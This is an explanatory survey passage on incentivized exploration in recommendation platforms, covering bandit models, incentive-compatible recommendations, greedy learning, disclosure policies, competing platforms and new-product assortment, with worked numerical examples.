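# Incentives for exploration in recommendation systems whose users both consume and produce information

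## How one user's choice informs the next

A recommendation system uses what earlier users found out about restaurants, films, products or routes to advise later ones. Each user therefore consumes information from earlier users and, by making a choice, produces information for later ones. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) point out in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* that a navigation app, for instance, gets data on how slow a road is only when drivers take it. A driver who cares only about her own trip has no reason to take the road the app has the least data on. Economists and computer scientists study how to get self-interested people to try uncertain options when the knowledge gained will mostly benefit others, a problem called *incentivized exploration*.

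*Inducing Exploration in Service Platforms*, by Bimpikis and Papanastasiou, gives the example of a customer choosing between two providers of the same service on a platform. Provider A has eight good reviews and two bad ones, and provider B has one of each. The customer sensibly picks A and adds another review to its record. The next customer sees nearly the same reviews and also picks A. As long as A's good reviews outnumber its bad ones, nobody picks B, and B's record stays at two reviews. But in the model the paper uses, a provider with one good and one bad review is equally likely to satisfy any share of customers between 0 and 1. So there is a one-in-five chance that B would satisfy more than 80% of customers, the rate A's reviews suggest, but customers will never learn whether it would because they keep picking A.

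None of these customers has made a mistake. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2019) observe in *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* that a person who explores typically bears all of the downside, while the upside is spread over many later users. As a result, observations come in more slowly and from an unrepresentative group (the ratings of a film may come mostly from people who like that type of film). In the worst case, nobody ever discovers the best option.

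### The basic model

Most of the theory builds on a simple model, which *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) sets out for two options. In it, T users arrive one at a time. Each user sees a message from the platform, picks an option, gets a reward between 0 and 1, and leaves for good. The platform sees the choice and the reward, but other users see neither unless the platform tells them. Exploration is needed because nobody, including the platform, learns what reward the other option would have given.

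The *platform* here is the long-lived party that sees past outcomes and decides what to tell each user. Slivkins's examples are Yelp, Waze, Netflix and Amazon. (The papers usually call the platform the "principal", the users "agents" and the options "arms" or "actions".) Each option has a fixed value, its average payoff, which nobody knows at the start. The platform and users all know and share the same *prior*, the probabilities of the different possible values before any outcome comes in.

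Users are *myopic*, meaning they consider only the payoff of the present choice, which is in the self-interest of someone who will choose only once. Each user takes the option with the higher expected value, given the prior and whatever the platform has told her. *Exploitation* is choosing the option that looks best on present information, and *exploration* is choosing one that does not, because the outcome will inform later choices. The benchmark for both is the *social planner*, a hypothetical decision-maker who picks every user's option to maximize the total payoff of all users. The planner explores whenever the information is worth more to later users than the payoff given up by the user who gathers it.

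A real platform can recommend options but cannot choose for its users. Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026) stress the importance of this limit in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*. All of the platform's data come through its users' choices, so if users ignore its advice to explore, it never gets the observations it needs to learn.

Hence the requirement at the centre of the theory. A recommendation is *incentive-compatible* if the user does best to follow it, given what she knows and how the platform makes recommendations. In symbols, write v(a) for the value of option a. Telling user t to take a is incentive-compatible if, for every other option b,

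E[ v(a) − v(b) | user t is told to take a, and all earlier users did as they were told ] ≥ 0.

The condition after the bar matters most. It means that the user infers what the platform must have seen to send her this message. She can do this only if she knows the rule that turns past outcomes into messages. The theory therefore also needs *commitment*, meaning that the platform fixes its rule in advance and that users know the rule and believe the platform will keep to it.

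Bimpikis and Papanastasiou defend commitment as a reasonable assumption for online platforms, because algorithms chosen beforehand generate what users see, and adjusting the content by hand across so many products would cost too much. This is a decent argument that platforms follow a fixed rule, but a weaker one that users know the rule, since few diners could explain how a restaurant site orders its listings. Immorlica and colleagues concede that the assumption is idealized but think that some form of it is probably needed to make progress. The basic model also assumes that each user knows her exact place in the queue. Ramalingam and colleagues note that the earlier guarantees cover even a customer who is certain of being number 113,495.

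### The planner's problem

If users did whatever the platform told them, the platform would face the planner's problem, known as the *multi-armed bandit*. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a news site that picks one headline for each visitor and sees only whether that visitor clicks. If the site always shows headline 1, it cannot learn whether headline 2 would do better. If it alternates between the two, it keeps showing the worse headline to half of its visitors.

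The usual measure of success is *regret*, the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best option:

R(T) = T × (value of the best option) − (expected total payoff of the T users).

If regret grows in proportion to the number of users, T, the average loss per user never shrinks, however much data users leave behind. This literature uses "failing to learn" to mean this case. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per user falls towards zero.

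With noisy payoffs, a simple method attains regret of order √T. It alternates between the two options until the average payoff of one is clearly higher, then stays with that one.

1. After t users, each option has had about t/2 trials, so chance alone can still shift its average by something like 1/√t.
2. If the method is still alternating at that point, the two values cannot differ by much more than 1/√t, since a larger difference would already have shown.
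3. So each of the t users has lost at most about 1/√t on average, and together they have lost about t × 1/√t = √t.

In the chapter that sets out the basic model, Slivkins proves this up to a logarithmic factor and states the matching bound, that no method does better than order √T in the worst case. For a million users √T is 1,000, which is a thousandth of a unit of payoff per user, ignoring constants and logarithms. A loss that stayed at 0.05 per user would total 50,000.

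In this basic form, the problem of how to explore has a good solution. The remaining problem is getting users to follow it.

### A running example

A small numerical example illustrates the difficulty. It uses a simpler version of the model, introduced by Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry in 2014, in which a single trial reveals an option's value exactly.

Option 1 is worth 0.2 with probability 1/3 and 0.8 with probability 2/3, so its expected value is 0.6. Option 2 is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its expected value is 0.5. The two values are independent. Option 1 is like a restaurant from a reliable chain, and option 2 is like a new place that is either superb or dreadful.

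Under *full transparency*, every user sees all past choices and outcomes. User 1 takes option 1, because its expected value is 0.6 and option 2's is 0.5. If option 1 turns out to be worth only 0.2, user 2 will try option 2 for her own sake, and from then on everybody knows both values. But if option 1 turns out to be worth 0.8, user 2 prefers a sure 0.8 to an expected 0.5 and also takes option 1. Her choice reveals nothing new, so every later user faces the same comparison and nobody ever tries option 2.

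| Value of option 1 | Value of option 2 | Probability | Long-run payoff per user under full transparency | Long-run payoff per user if both options get a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | about 0.733 | 0.8 |

The whole loss comes from the top row, where option 2 is excellent and nobody knows it.

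Suppose a planner takes over just after user 1 has found that option 1 is worth 0.8. Sending one user to option 2 lowers that user's expected payoff by 0.3, from 0.8 to 0.5. Half of the time option 2 turns out to be worth 1, and every later user gains 0.2. Otherwise it is worth 0, and later users go back to option 1 and lose nothing. Each later user therefore gains 0.1 on average, so the planner explores if more than three users remain after the one who explores. With a thousand users in all, exploring lowers one user's expected payoff by 0.3 and raises the combined expected payoff of later users by nearly 100. No user would choose to explore on her own, because the gain goes entirely to other users.

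Under transparency, regret grows by about 1/15 of a unit per user indefinitely, reaching roughly 67 units over a thousand users. If a planner takes over starting with user 2, total regret is 0.5 however many users come, with 0.2 from user 1, 0.3 from user 2, and none afterwards.

(Strictly, a planner who also controlled user 1 would send *her* to option 2. This costs only 0.1, and one trial settles everything, since a value of 1 beats both possible values of option 1 and a value of 0 loses to both. But before the first outcome the platform knows nothing that user 1 does not know too, so it has no information with which to change her mind.)

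The example also shows what incentive compatibility requires. If the platform hides past outcomes and tells user 2 to take option 2 no matter what user 1 found, she learns nothing from the message because she knows the rule. Her estimates stay at 0.6 and 0.5, so she takes option 1. If the platform instead recommends option 2 only after seeing a 0.2, she can infer the 0.2 from the recommendation and follows it. But she would have made the same choice under full transparency, so the platform gains no exploration. Any recommendation policy that improves on transparency has to lie between these two rules.

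### Users who will not explore, and platforms that will not ask

The discussion so far has assumed that the platform and the planner have the same goal. Slivkins acknowledges that the platform would often be a for-profit company, but he assumes its goal is well aligned with social welfare. That assumption may not hold. *Steering the Herd* (2025) distinguishes between an "altruistic planner" and a "biased planner". A recommender that wants people to visit a business if and only if the business is good is altruistic. A political campaign that chooses what voters see is biased, and it may prefer voters to be less well informed when its candidate seems to be losing.

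Exploration may thus fall short of what a social planner would choose for two separate reasons. Users may refuse to explore even though the platform wants them to, or the platform may not want exploration in the first place.

The second problem can arise from impatience alone. Suppose that in the running example the platform gives each user's payoff δ times the weight of the previous user's, where δ is below 1. After a 0.8, one trial of option 2 still sacrifices 0.3 in payoff, and the later gains are now worth 0.1 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which for a very long line of users equals 0.1 × δ/(1 − δ). This exceeds 0.3 only if δ is above 0.75. A less patient platform would leave option 2 untried even if its users followed every recommendation. A platform that earns a commission on option 1 and none on option 2 has a more obvious reason to leave option 2 untried.

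A new restaurant may have two reviews and no visitors because the platform wants users to explore but cannot get them to, or because it could get them to explore but prefers not to. An outside observer may be unable to tell which. Better-designed recommendations, or payments to the first visitors, can help in the first case but not in the second.

### Origins

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) analyzed the users' side of the problem before recommendation platforms were common. In its model, several players face the same two-armed bandit and learn from one another's experiments. Information is then a public good, so each player would like the others to do the experimenting, which is the free-rider effect. The encouragement effect pushes the other way. If a player's experimenting today leads others to experiment sooner, that player will learn from their results too, and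 so has a reason to experiment more.

*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) shows that players in the Bolton–Harris setting, who choose repeatedly, can overcome free-riding completely if they can revise their choices often enough and respond to one another's past behaviour. Roughly, everyone threatens to stop experimenting if anyone shirks, and a shirker would then lose the benefit of everybody else's trials. A user who chooses once and leaves has no later choices to improve and nothing to fear from such a threat, so only the free-rider effect remains for her.

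In the same year, *The Market for Evaluations*, by Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser, dealt directly with product reviews. In its simplest game, two people consider a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each gains 10 from a good product and loses 12 from a bad one, and both learn which it is once either has tried it. Whoever goes first loses 1 on average, while the other gains 5 on average by buying only if the product proves good. Their combined gain would be 4 if one of them went first, but each does better by waiting whatever the other does, so neither tries the product and both get nothing.

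Avery and colleagues describe two further problems. First, the wrong person may try the product first. If the second player stands to gain 40 or lose 20, he will try it himself, for a joint expected payoff of 15, although the pair would get 19 if the other player tried it before him. Second, both players may be willing to buy but wait, each hoping the other will go first. In the basic model of incentivized exploration, identical users arrive in a fixed order, so neither problem arises, but early trials are still undersupplied.

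When people share how their choices turned out, their errors run in one direction. If a crowd goes to a bad restaurant, people soon learn that it is bad, but a good one that got off to a poor start or never got a first visitor may stay empty. In models of herding, by contrast, people see what others chose but not how it turned out, so a crowd can settle on a bad restaurant as easily as it can avoid a good one.

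## Models of users who see every past outcome

The simplest policy for a platform is full transparency, which is roughly what a review site offers. Under this policy, self-interested users choose the option that looks best on the public record. They make exactly the same choices as the *greedy algorithm*, which only exploits and never explores, so any result proved about the algorithm also holds for them.

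### How often nobody tries the second option

In the running example, nobody ever tries option 2 if option 1 turns out to be worth 0.8, which happens with probability 2/3. Slivkins presents a more general theorem, due to Mark Sellke. It covers noisy payoffs and any prior, including priors under which one option's value carries information about the other's. If option 1 is the one that looks better at the start, then

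P(nobody ever tries option 2) ≥ E[v(1)] − E[v(2)].

The right-hand side is just the difference between the two prior means. The proof is short.

1. Let Z be the expected value of option 1 minus the expected value of option 2, given all outcomes so far. Z starts at the difference in prior means, and a user takes option 2 only if Z has fallen to zero or below.
2. Each new outcome moves Z up or down, but on average leaves it where it was. If users expected the next outcome to raise Z, they would already have raised it.
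3. Now stop the clock when somebody first takes option 2, or after the last user if nobody does. The average of Z at that moment still equals its starting value (this is the optional stopping theorem).
4. If somebody took option 2, Z is at most 0 when the clock stops. If nobody did, Z is at most 1, because all values lie between 0 and 1.
5. So the average of Z at the stop is at most the probability that nobody took option 2. That average is also the difference in prior means, which gives the result.

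In the running example, the prior means are 0.6 and 0.5, so the theorem guarantees a failure probability of at least 0.1. The true probability is 2/3. Most of the gap comes from step 4. When the clock stops, Z is either 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 (with probability 2/3) or 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 (with probability 1/3), which averages to 0.1, but step 4 bounds Z only by 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

The bound can be zero even when the risk that users fail to explore is large. If option 2 had a 60% chance of being worth 1, the prior means would be equal and the bound would be zero. But if user 1 took option 1 and got 0.8, every later user would prefer a sure 0.8 to an expected 0.6. The theorem is useful because it is general, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often users fail to explore in any particular case.

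Users lose nothing by leaving option 2 untried if it is worse. But if the two values are independent, whether anybody ever tries option 2 depends only on how option 1 performs, so an untried option 2 is exactly as likely to be excellent as it was at the start. When it is excellent, every user loses the difference between the two values. The theorem's lower bound on the chance of this does not shrink as more users arrive, so regret grows in proportion to their number. Slivkins proves this for all independent priors that give every value between 0 and 1 positive density, provided one option looks better at the start. The chapter's explicit lower bound on regret is about 2.5 units of payoff per thousand users in the running example, where the true figure is 67.

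### Optimists, pessimists and other imperfect reasoners

Few diners update a prior by Bayes' rule, so one might hope that ordinary human error would supply the missing exploration. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, tested this hope with a much looser model of users. Each outcome is simply good or bad, and before the first user arrives each option already has N early reviews, perhaps from journalists or paid reviewers. A user who sees n reviews of an option may give it any score in the range

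average of the n reviews ± √(η/n),

and she takes the option with the higher score. An unbiased user scores each option at its average, an optimist at the top of the range, and a pessimist at the bottom. The number η sets how far users may stray from the average. With 25 reviews and η = 1, for instance, the range is 0.2 either way. Users may differ from one another, choose partly at random, or give more weight to recent reviews.

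For any mix of such users, there is a positive probability that none of them ever chooses the better option, and this probability does not fall as the number of users grows. This happens if the better option's early reviews are somewhat too low and the worse option's average never drops much below its true value afterwards. Users then stay with the worse option, so the better option never gets the additional reviews that would correct its average.

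For unbiased users, the probability of this is at least of order 1/√N when the two options are close in value. Earlier arguments relied on every early review of the better option being bad. If an option satisfies 60% of its customers and has ten early reviews, that happens about once in 10,000 times, whereas 1/√10 is about 0.3. (The paper leaves the constant in front of 1/√N unspecified, so 0.3 is not an estimate of the probability itself.)

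Pessimists have the same guaranteed failure rate as unbiased users, however pessimistic they are. Optimism lowers the chance of failure because the range is widest for options with few reviews, which draws optimists to them. That chance falls exponentially as η rises, but for any fixed η, regret still grows in proportion to the number of users, T. To avoid this linear growth, η has to rise with the logarithm of T, and the users then behave like UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm. Each user would have to be more optimistic the more people were going to come after her, and she has no selfish reason to be.

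The more encouraging result concerns mixed populations. If only a share q of users are optimists, regret for a given pair of options is at most of order

T × e^(−cη) + η/q,

where c is a positive constant. With 1% optimists instead of 100%, the second term is a hundred times larger, but it does not grow with T. The optimists keep going to the better option until its record is good enough to persuade everyone else. Banihashem and colleagues point out that psychologists have documented optimism well, though they do not claim that optimists are typical.

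They also simulated a thousand users choosing between options with success rates of 55% and 45%, or 51% and 49%. Users often got stuck on the worse option, and the less optimistic they were, the more often this happened. A later paper, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), stresses that deliberate exploration is needed even if individual users do some exploring.

### Options that carry information about one another

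In the model of Banihashem and colleagues, trying one option teaches users nothing about the other. Real options are often related. For example, two branches of a chain have similar kitchens, and a shop that tries a price of £10 learns something about demand at £11. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows when such relations make exploration unnecessary.

In one model, users know a list of possible scenarios, each of which assigns a value to every option. Each user finds the scenario that best fits the payoffs so far and takes the best option in that scenario. This greedy algorithm succeeds, with regret growing only as the logarithm of T, if the true scenario has *self-identifiability*, meaning that the exact value of any suboptimal option is enough to prove that it is suboptimal. For example, suppose users know that the values of two options add up to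 1. If they learn that option 1 is worth 0.4, they know without trying option 2 that it is worth 0.6 and is therefore better.

If the property fails, there is a *decoy*, a false scenario in which an option that is actually inferior keeps its true value but is the best one available. In the running example, when option 1 is worth 0.8 and option 2 is worth 1, a decoy is the scenario in which option 1 is worth 0.8 and option 2 is worth 0. However many times users choose option 1, its payoffs fit both scenarios equally well. Slivkins and colleagues prove that if a decoy exists and users start with one noisy observation of each option, then with positive probability they choose the decoy's best option forever.

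Decoys are common. The greedy algorithm fails in almost all cases where an option's value is a linear function of its known features, and in almost all cases where users know only that similar options have similar values. When it does succeed, it is because self-identifiability makes the problem so easy that any algorithm would succeed if it avoided options it already knew to be inferior.

The resulting regret may still be tiny, even if it grows in proportion to T. The theorem gives only a lower bound on the probability of getting stuck, of the form e^(−cK/Γ²), where K is the number of options, Γ measures how far the decoy's values are from those of rival scenarios, and c is a constant. With ten options and a Γ of 0.1, the exponent is −1,000c. The true probability may be far higher, but the theorem does not establish a failure rate that a platform would notice. Slivkins and colleagues note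 that large-scale experiments have given mixed results, with the greedy algorithm doing well in some settings.

### Users who explore because their tastes differ

The models so far assume that all users want the same thing. If users' preferences differ, some will choose options that others avoid, and everyone can learn from their outcomes. For example, a diner who loves spicy food may go to a Sichuan restaurant despite its mediocre rating. She is exploiting, given her tastes, but her review is as useful to later diners as if she had been exploring.

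Kannan and colleagues (2018), Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2021) and Raghavan and colleagues (2023) proved that this can be enough for the greedy algorithm to come close to the best possible regret. Their results rest on two conditions:

- The value of an option to a user is a linear function of her known characteristics, that is, a weighted sum with unknown weights. One user's outcome can then improve the prediction for a very different user.
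- Those characteristics vary enough from user to user that the choices people make for their own sake supply data on all the weights.

Banihashem and colleagues call these assumptions very strong, and results from Slivkins and colleagues suggest that neither is easy to drop. With linear values, the greedy algorithm succeeds if users are diverse enough but may fail if they vary in only a few respects. If users know only that similar people get similar value from similar options, the algorithm fails in almost all cases, even with diverse users. The spice-lover's review helps a diner who hates chillies only if that diner can work out how much the chillies affected the rating.

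Having a very large number of options can also make up for the lack of exploration. Banihashem and colleagues cite results for options whose values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If there are many more than √T options, where T is the number of users (for a million users, many more than a thousand), the greedy algorithm's average loss per user goes to zero as T grows. With that many options, plenty are nearly as good as the best.

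### Why different tastes call for more discoveries

Diversity also makes the task harder. One excellent option is enough if everyone wants the same thing, but users with different tastes need to find out about every good option, because each may be somebody's favourite. Koh and Li (2025) study this problem in *Balanced Social Learning*, using a model with two options, each either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0).

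On top of this common value, each user gets a personal bonus between 0 and λ from each option, and she knows her own bonuses. All users share a *belief* about each option, which is the probability that it is good given the public record. Each user takes the option with the higher sum of belief and bonus. Once the two beliefs are more than λ apart, every user takes the option with the higher belief, whatever her bonuses. Koh and Li count learning as successful if the loss per user eventually falls to zero. This test is more lenient than total regret because it ignores early users' losses.

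If the leading option is bad, its outcomes eventually reveal this and users return to the other option. Users can therefore lose out permanently only when both options are good. In that case the leader's reputation keeps improving while the other option, with no new customers, cannot catch up. Koh and Li prove that under full transparency this happens with positive probability whenever λ is between 0 and 1, where tastes matter but a strong enough reputation can override them. It cannot happen if λ is 0, because one good option then satisfies everybody, or if λ is 1 or more, because each option then always attracts some users, whatever its record.

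A small calculation shows how quickly a good option can disappear. Let λ be 0.3, with bonuses distributed uniformly. Restaurants A and B are both good, but each starts with an estimated 40% chance of being good. Only bad restaurants serve disastrous meals, and they do so half the time.

1. User 1 happens to prefer A and has no disaster there. The belief in A rises from 40% to 57%.
2. User 2 also goes to A about nine times in ten, because few people like B enough to make up the difference. The belief in A rises to 73%.
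3. The gap is now 0.33, which is more than 0.3. Nobody goes to B again, although half of all users would be happier there.

Now suppose that a bad restaurant serves a disastrous meal only one time in twenty. It would take 25 uneventful visits to A, and none to B, for the gap between the beliefs in A and B to exceed 0.3. Somebody with a taste for B will almost certainly have gone there long before then, and the belief in B will have started to rise as well. Slower learning thus gives people who like B more time to try it before the gap grows too large. This benefit does not arise with a single product, and in that case Acemoglu and colleagues (2022) find that faster learning from reviews is better.

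### Why rare bad news works and vague ratings do not

Making outcomes less informative always slows learning, but it does not always keep the two options level. Koh and Li's main theorem identifies the kinds of slow learning that do. It tracks the log-odds of each belief, log(belief / (1 − belief)), and uses two quantities. The *drift* is the average rise in log-odds after one visit to a good option, and the *noise* is the variance of that change. As outcomes become less and less informative, the probability of success approaches 1 only if

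drift → 0 and noise/drift → 0.

Rare bad news meets both conditions. If a bad option produces a disaster with probability p and a good option never does, every visit to a good option raises its log-odds of being good by exactly −log(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. The only randomness is in which users arrive, and that averages out over many small steps.

Vague ratings fail the second condition. Suppose each rating is the true value plus a bell-curve error with standard deviation σ. The drift is 1/(2σ²) and the noise is 1/σ², so the noise is twice the drift however large σ is. Vaguer ratings move beliefs more slowly, but users need correspondingly more of them to learn anything, so lucky streaks are just as likely to make one option look better than the other. In a simulation by Koh and Li with σ = 5, two good options started level. Somewhere between the 100th and the 200th user,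 one of them had a run of high ratings, and users then abandoned the other.

Conclusive good news is the worst case. Suppose a good option occasionally has a success that no bad option could have. The first such success raises users' belief that the option is good to 100%. The other option has had none, so belief in it is no higher than its starting level, which the model assumes is below 1 − λ. The gap between the two beliefs therefore immediately exceeds λ. When both options are good, users always end up abandoning one of them, however rare these successes are.

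The two options must also start out reasonably even. Koh and Li consider an idealized process with no randomness, in which each option's log-odds rise at a rate equal to the share of users who currently choose it. The log-odds of both options must rise without limit. This condition holds if the starting beliefs and the spread of tastes are the same for both options or differ only slightly, but it can fail if one option has a large head start.

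Koh and Li prove that when the start is even enough in this sense and bad news is rare (p is small), the probability of failure is at most 2e^(−K/p), where K depends on the starting beliefs and on tastes. Halving p squares the exponential factor. They suggest that in practice bad news may not need to be very rare, but the theorem gives no single figure for how rare it must be, since K varies from one market to another.

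A platform can choose what to tell later users about a customer's experience, though it cannot control what that customer learns from it. Koh and Li suggest letting customers report fraudulent products, which the platform might then remove, while grouping favourable reviews into coarser categories. Later users would see the details of bad reviews, and a run of very favourable reviews would give a product less of an advantage over others.

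### Silence followed by disclosure

Koh and Li then propose a two-stage policy for a platform that does not have to be transparent. For a period fixed in advance, the platform publishes no outcomes. Users have only their starting beliefs and their own tastes to guide them, so some of them choose each option. At the end of the period, the platform releases everything it has collected and is fully transparent from then on. By making this first period long enough, the platform can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as it likes. The policy works with any kind of informative outcome, including the vague ratings and conclusive good news that cause failures under transparency.

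The length of the silence must not depend on the results the platform observes. If the platform ended the silence as soon as it had striking results, users would draw conclusions from continued silence, and their beliefs could diverge again.

The only requirement is that the starting beliefs differ by less than λ, so that some users choose each option without any persuasion. The original running example does not meet this requirement, because its users have identical tastes and would all take option 1 during a silence. Silence only protects exploration that differences in taste already produce.

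The silent period also hurts many of the users who arrive during it. If A is good and B is bad but the two look equally promising, about half of these users choose B, including many whom published reviews would have warned off. Koh and Li acknowledge that the policy is stark. They also note that sites such as Trustpilot, where customers can review almost any business, limit how far a platform can control what users know.

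If users start out favoring one option too strongly, the platform must first lower their opinion of it. Suppose λ is 0.3 and beliefs start at 60% for A and 20% for B, so everyone chooses A.

1. The platform waits until it is nearly sure whether A is good.
2. It then issues either a favourable or a doubtful message about A. It sends the doubtful one whenever A is bad, and also two-thirds of the time when A is good.
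3. After the doubtful message, users put the chance that A is good at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4), or 50%. The gap to B is now 0.3, and by shading the probabilities slightly the platform can bring it just below 0.3, so that B's keenest fans go to B.
4. A period of silence follows, and then full disclosure.

The policy fails only if A is good, the platform sends the favourable message, and B is good too, which has probability 0.6 × 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.04. Under transparency with conclusive bad news, learning would fail whenever both options were good, with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Koh and Li prove that no policy can reduce the probability of failure below 0.04 in this case. A platform that may only withhold or release genuine reviews, much as in selective data disclosure, can get arbitrarily close to 0.04 if each review changes beliefs only slightly.

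### What AI shopping agents add to the record

Even a transparent platform can show users only what it records. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) examines how this limit affects markets in which AI agents shop for people. In its example, a customer looking for a caterer, or her agent, can pay to run a series of checks before booking, such as whether the caterer is free on the day and can handle a guest's dietary restriction. The results help later customers decide which caterers are worth checking.

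Customers explore more when checks cost less, because they look into a caterer only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. At a lower cost, they keep considering doubtful caterers for longer. Lucier and colleagues prove that if agents make the same checks cheaper, the market accumulates more information in the long run and consumers are better off.

Letting agents check more before a booking has a less certain effect. If a single fee covers all the checks and the platform records the result of each one, the market still learns more. But if the platform records only whether the caterer passed overall, the extra checks can leave later customers less informed and worse off. The record doesn't distinguish a caterer who was fully booked that day from one who cannot cook without nuts, so customers may give up on a useful caterer too early. In simulations without the detailed record, giving agents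 more to check sometimes increased the number of useful firms that customers abandoned, and this persisted in longer runs.

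## Models of platforms that pursue their own profit

In the models so far, the platform is willing to explore, and the difficulty is persuading users to do so. But a platform that pursues profit may lose users or sales by exploring, and sometimes it earns more if users know less. Some of these platforms explore less than a social planner would. Others ignore the losses that their exploration imposes on early users, or steer users to options from which nobody learns anything useful.

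### Users who can leave for a rival

*Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) studies two platforms that offer the same options and compete for the same stream of users. Each user picks a platform, the platform picks an option for her, and only that platform sees the outcome. Each platform commits to an algorithm before the first user arrives and aims to attract as many users as possible. Users know both algorithms and their own place in the order of arrival, but not past outcomes or which platform earlier users chose.

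Suppose that each user chooses the platform with the higher expected payoff for her and tosses a coin if the payoffs are equal. Each platform then does best by using the greedy algorithm. The running example, where the two options have expected values of 0.6 and 0.5, shows why. Platform G is greedy, while platform E gives its first user option 1 and its second user option 2, whatever the first user found.

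1. User 1 expects 0.6 from either platform, so she tosses a coin.
2. User 2 does not know which way the coin fell. G offers her 0.7 if it has already served user 1, because it will switch to option 2 after a bad outcome, and 0.6 if it has not. That averages 0.65. E offers 0.5 if it has served user 1 and 0.6 if it has not, which averages 0.55. User 2 picks G.
3. E has learned nothing since, so it still offers user 3 an average of 0.55, while G's offer has risen to about 0.72. User 3 also picks G, and so does everyone after her.

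E would have been the better platform in the long run, because it would have learned both values after two users. But user 2 will not choose E, because E might use that user to explore.

*Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) restates this theory and adds simulations. Under its general theorem, a platform facing a greedy rival loses every user from the first step at which it departs from the greedy choice. If the coin that breaks ties favours one platform even slightly, that platform can win all but the first few users.

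The result changes when competition is softer, as when a small share of users choose a platform at random, perhaps because they know nothing about the platforms' reputations. An exploring platform then keeps receiving some data however bad it looks at first. Mansour and colleagues prove that if its algorithm is sufficiently better, it eventually wins every user who does not choose at random. For example, an algorithm whose loss on its nth user shrinks like 1/√n beats one whose loss shrinks only like 1/∛n.

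A rival can beat any exploring algorithm by copying it and making the greedy choice a small part of the time. The copy learns less from each user, but it looks slightly better to the next user, so it attracts most users. There is therefore usually no pair of algorithms that both platforms would want to keep.

If users' choices respond only gradually to differences in quality, a smaller technical advantage is enough to win, but the better platform ends up with only slightly more than half of the users. If all users choose at random, a platform that cares only about its market share has no reason to improve its algorithm. The incentive to explore is therefore strongest when competition is moderate. Economists have long described a similar "inverted U" relationship between competition and innovation, but they usually explain it by the cost of research. In these models, exploration can hurt a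 platform even if the technology is free, because it temporarily makes the service worse.

In the simulations by Aridor and colleagues, 2,000 users choose between two platforms by comparing the average payoff of each platform's last 100 users. Each platform has ten options and runs one of three algorithms: a greedy algorithm, one that explores at random 5% of the time, or *Thompson Sampling*, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best given the data so far.

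When many options were either very good or very bad, and each platform had served just 20 users before competing, Thompson Sampling won only 31% of users against the greedy algorithm. In at least half of these runs, all users chose the same platform. Thompson Sampling won 75% of users when each platform had served 500 beforehand. When one option had an average reward of 0.7 and the other nine had 0.5, Thompson Sampling won 68% of users even with just 20 served beforehand, probably because no option was bad enough for exploration to do much harm.

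In the simulations, users who choose at random also helped Thompson Sampling gain market share, but slowly. In the problems with very good and very bad options, when one user in ten chose at random, its share was 43% after 2,000 users and 76% after 10,000. Without random users, its share stayed at about 30%.

### The first mover's data and reputation

A platform that opens first can explore without losing anyone to a rival. Aridor and colleagues gave one platform a head start of 200 users and found that Thompson Sampling was its best choice, whatever the newcomer did. The newcomer often did best with the greedy algorithm.

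A head start gives a platform both data and a reputation, and the simulations separate the two. In one version, the established platform's early outcomes do not count towards its reputation. In the other, its algorithm discards the early data but the platform keeps its reputation. The table gives the share of users that a greedy newcomer won after opening, again in the problems with very good and very bad options.

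| What the established platform keeps from its head start | Newcomer's share if the established platform used Thompson Sampling | Newcomer's share if the established platform was greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data and reputation | 12% | 30% |
| Data only | 15% | 33% |
| Reputation only | 34% | 33% |

Each advantage is large even without the other. Data help the platform much more if it explored while it had no competitors, because it learns more from 200 well-chosen trials than from 200 repetitions of the option that looked best.

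In the simulations, the head start that keeps rivals out also left users better off than when both platforms opened together, because at least one platform explored. Users fared about as badly under a monopoly as with two platforms that opened together, but only because Aridor and colleagues assume that a monopolist picks the greedy algorithm as the cheapest to run. They note that a monopolist who cared about users' payoffs would choose the best algorithm available, and would learn faster than two platforms that split the market.

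Competing platforms in these models explore too little because users judge them on current quality and can switch freely. The platforms also cannot set prices. Aridor and colleagues suggest that platforms with that ability might keep early users by compensating them for exploring.

### New products in a limited display

Even without a rival, a platform loses sales when it gives space to an unproven product. Baek, Dinev and Lykouris (2026), in *Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions*, study a marketplace that can show each user only a few products. Each product has a weight that measures how attractive it is, and a user buys product i with probability

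(weight of i) / (1 + total weight of the products shown),

where the 1 stands for buying nothing. A new product starts with a known, low weight. The first buyer leaves a review that reveals its true weight to everyone. The platform earns the same amount from every sale.

Suppose a page has two places and two proven products have weights of 2 and 1. Showing both produces a sale 75% of the time. A new product starts with a weight of 0.5. Its true weight has a 10% chance of being 4 and is otherwise below 1. If the weight proves to be 4, the platform will show the new product next to the best proven one, and the chance of a sale will rise to 86%. Averaged over both cases, learning the true weight adds about 1.1 sales per hundred later users.

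How many sales the platform loses by trying out a new product depends on what else it shows. If it shows the new product alone, somebody buys it after three users on average. In that time the platform makes one sale instead of the 2.25 it would have made with the old display, a loss of 1.25. If it shows the new product next to the best proven one, the new product's first sale takes seven users on average, but four of the others buy the proven product. The platform therefore makes five sales instead of 5.25, a loss of 0.25.

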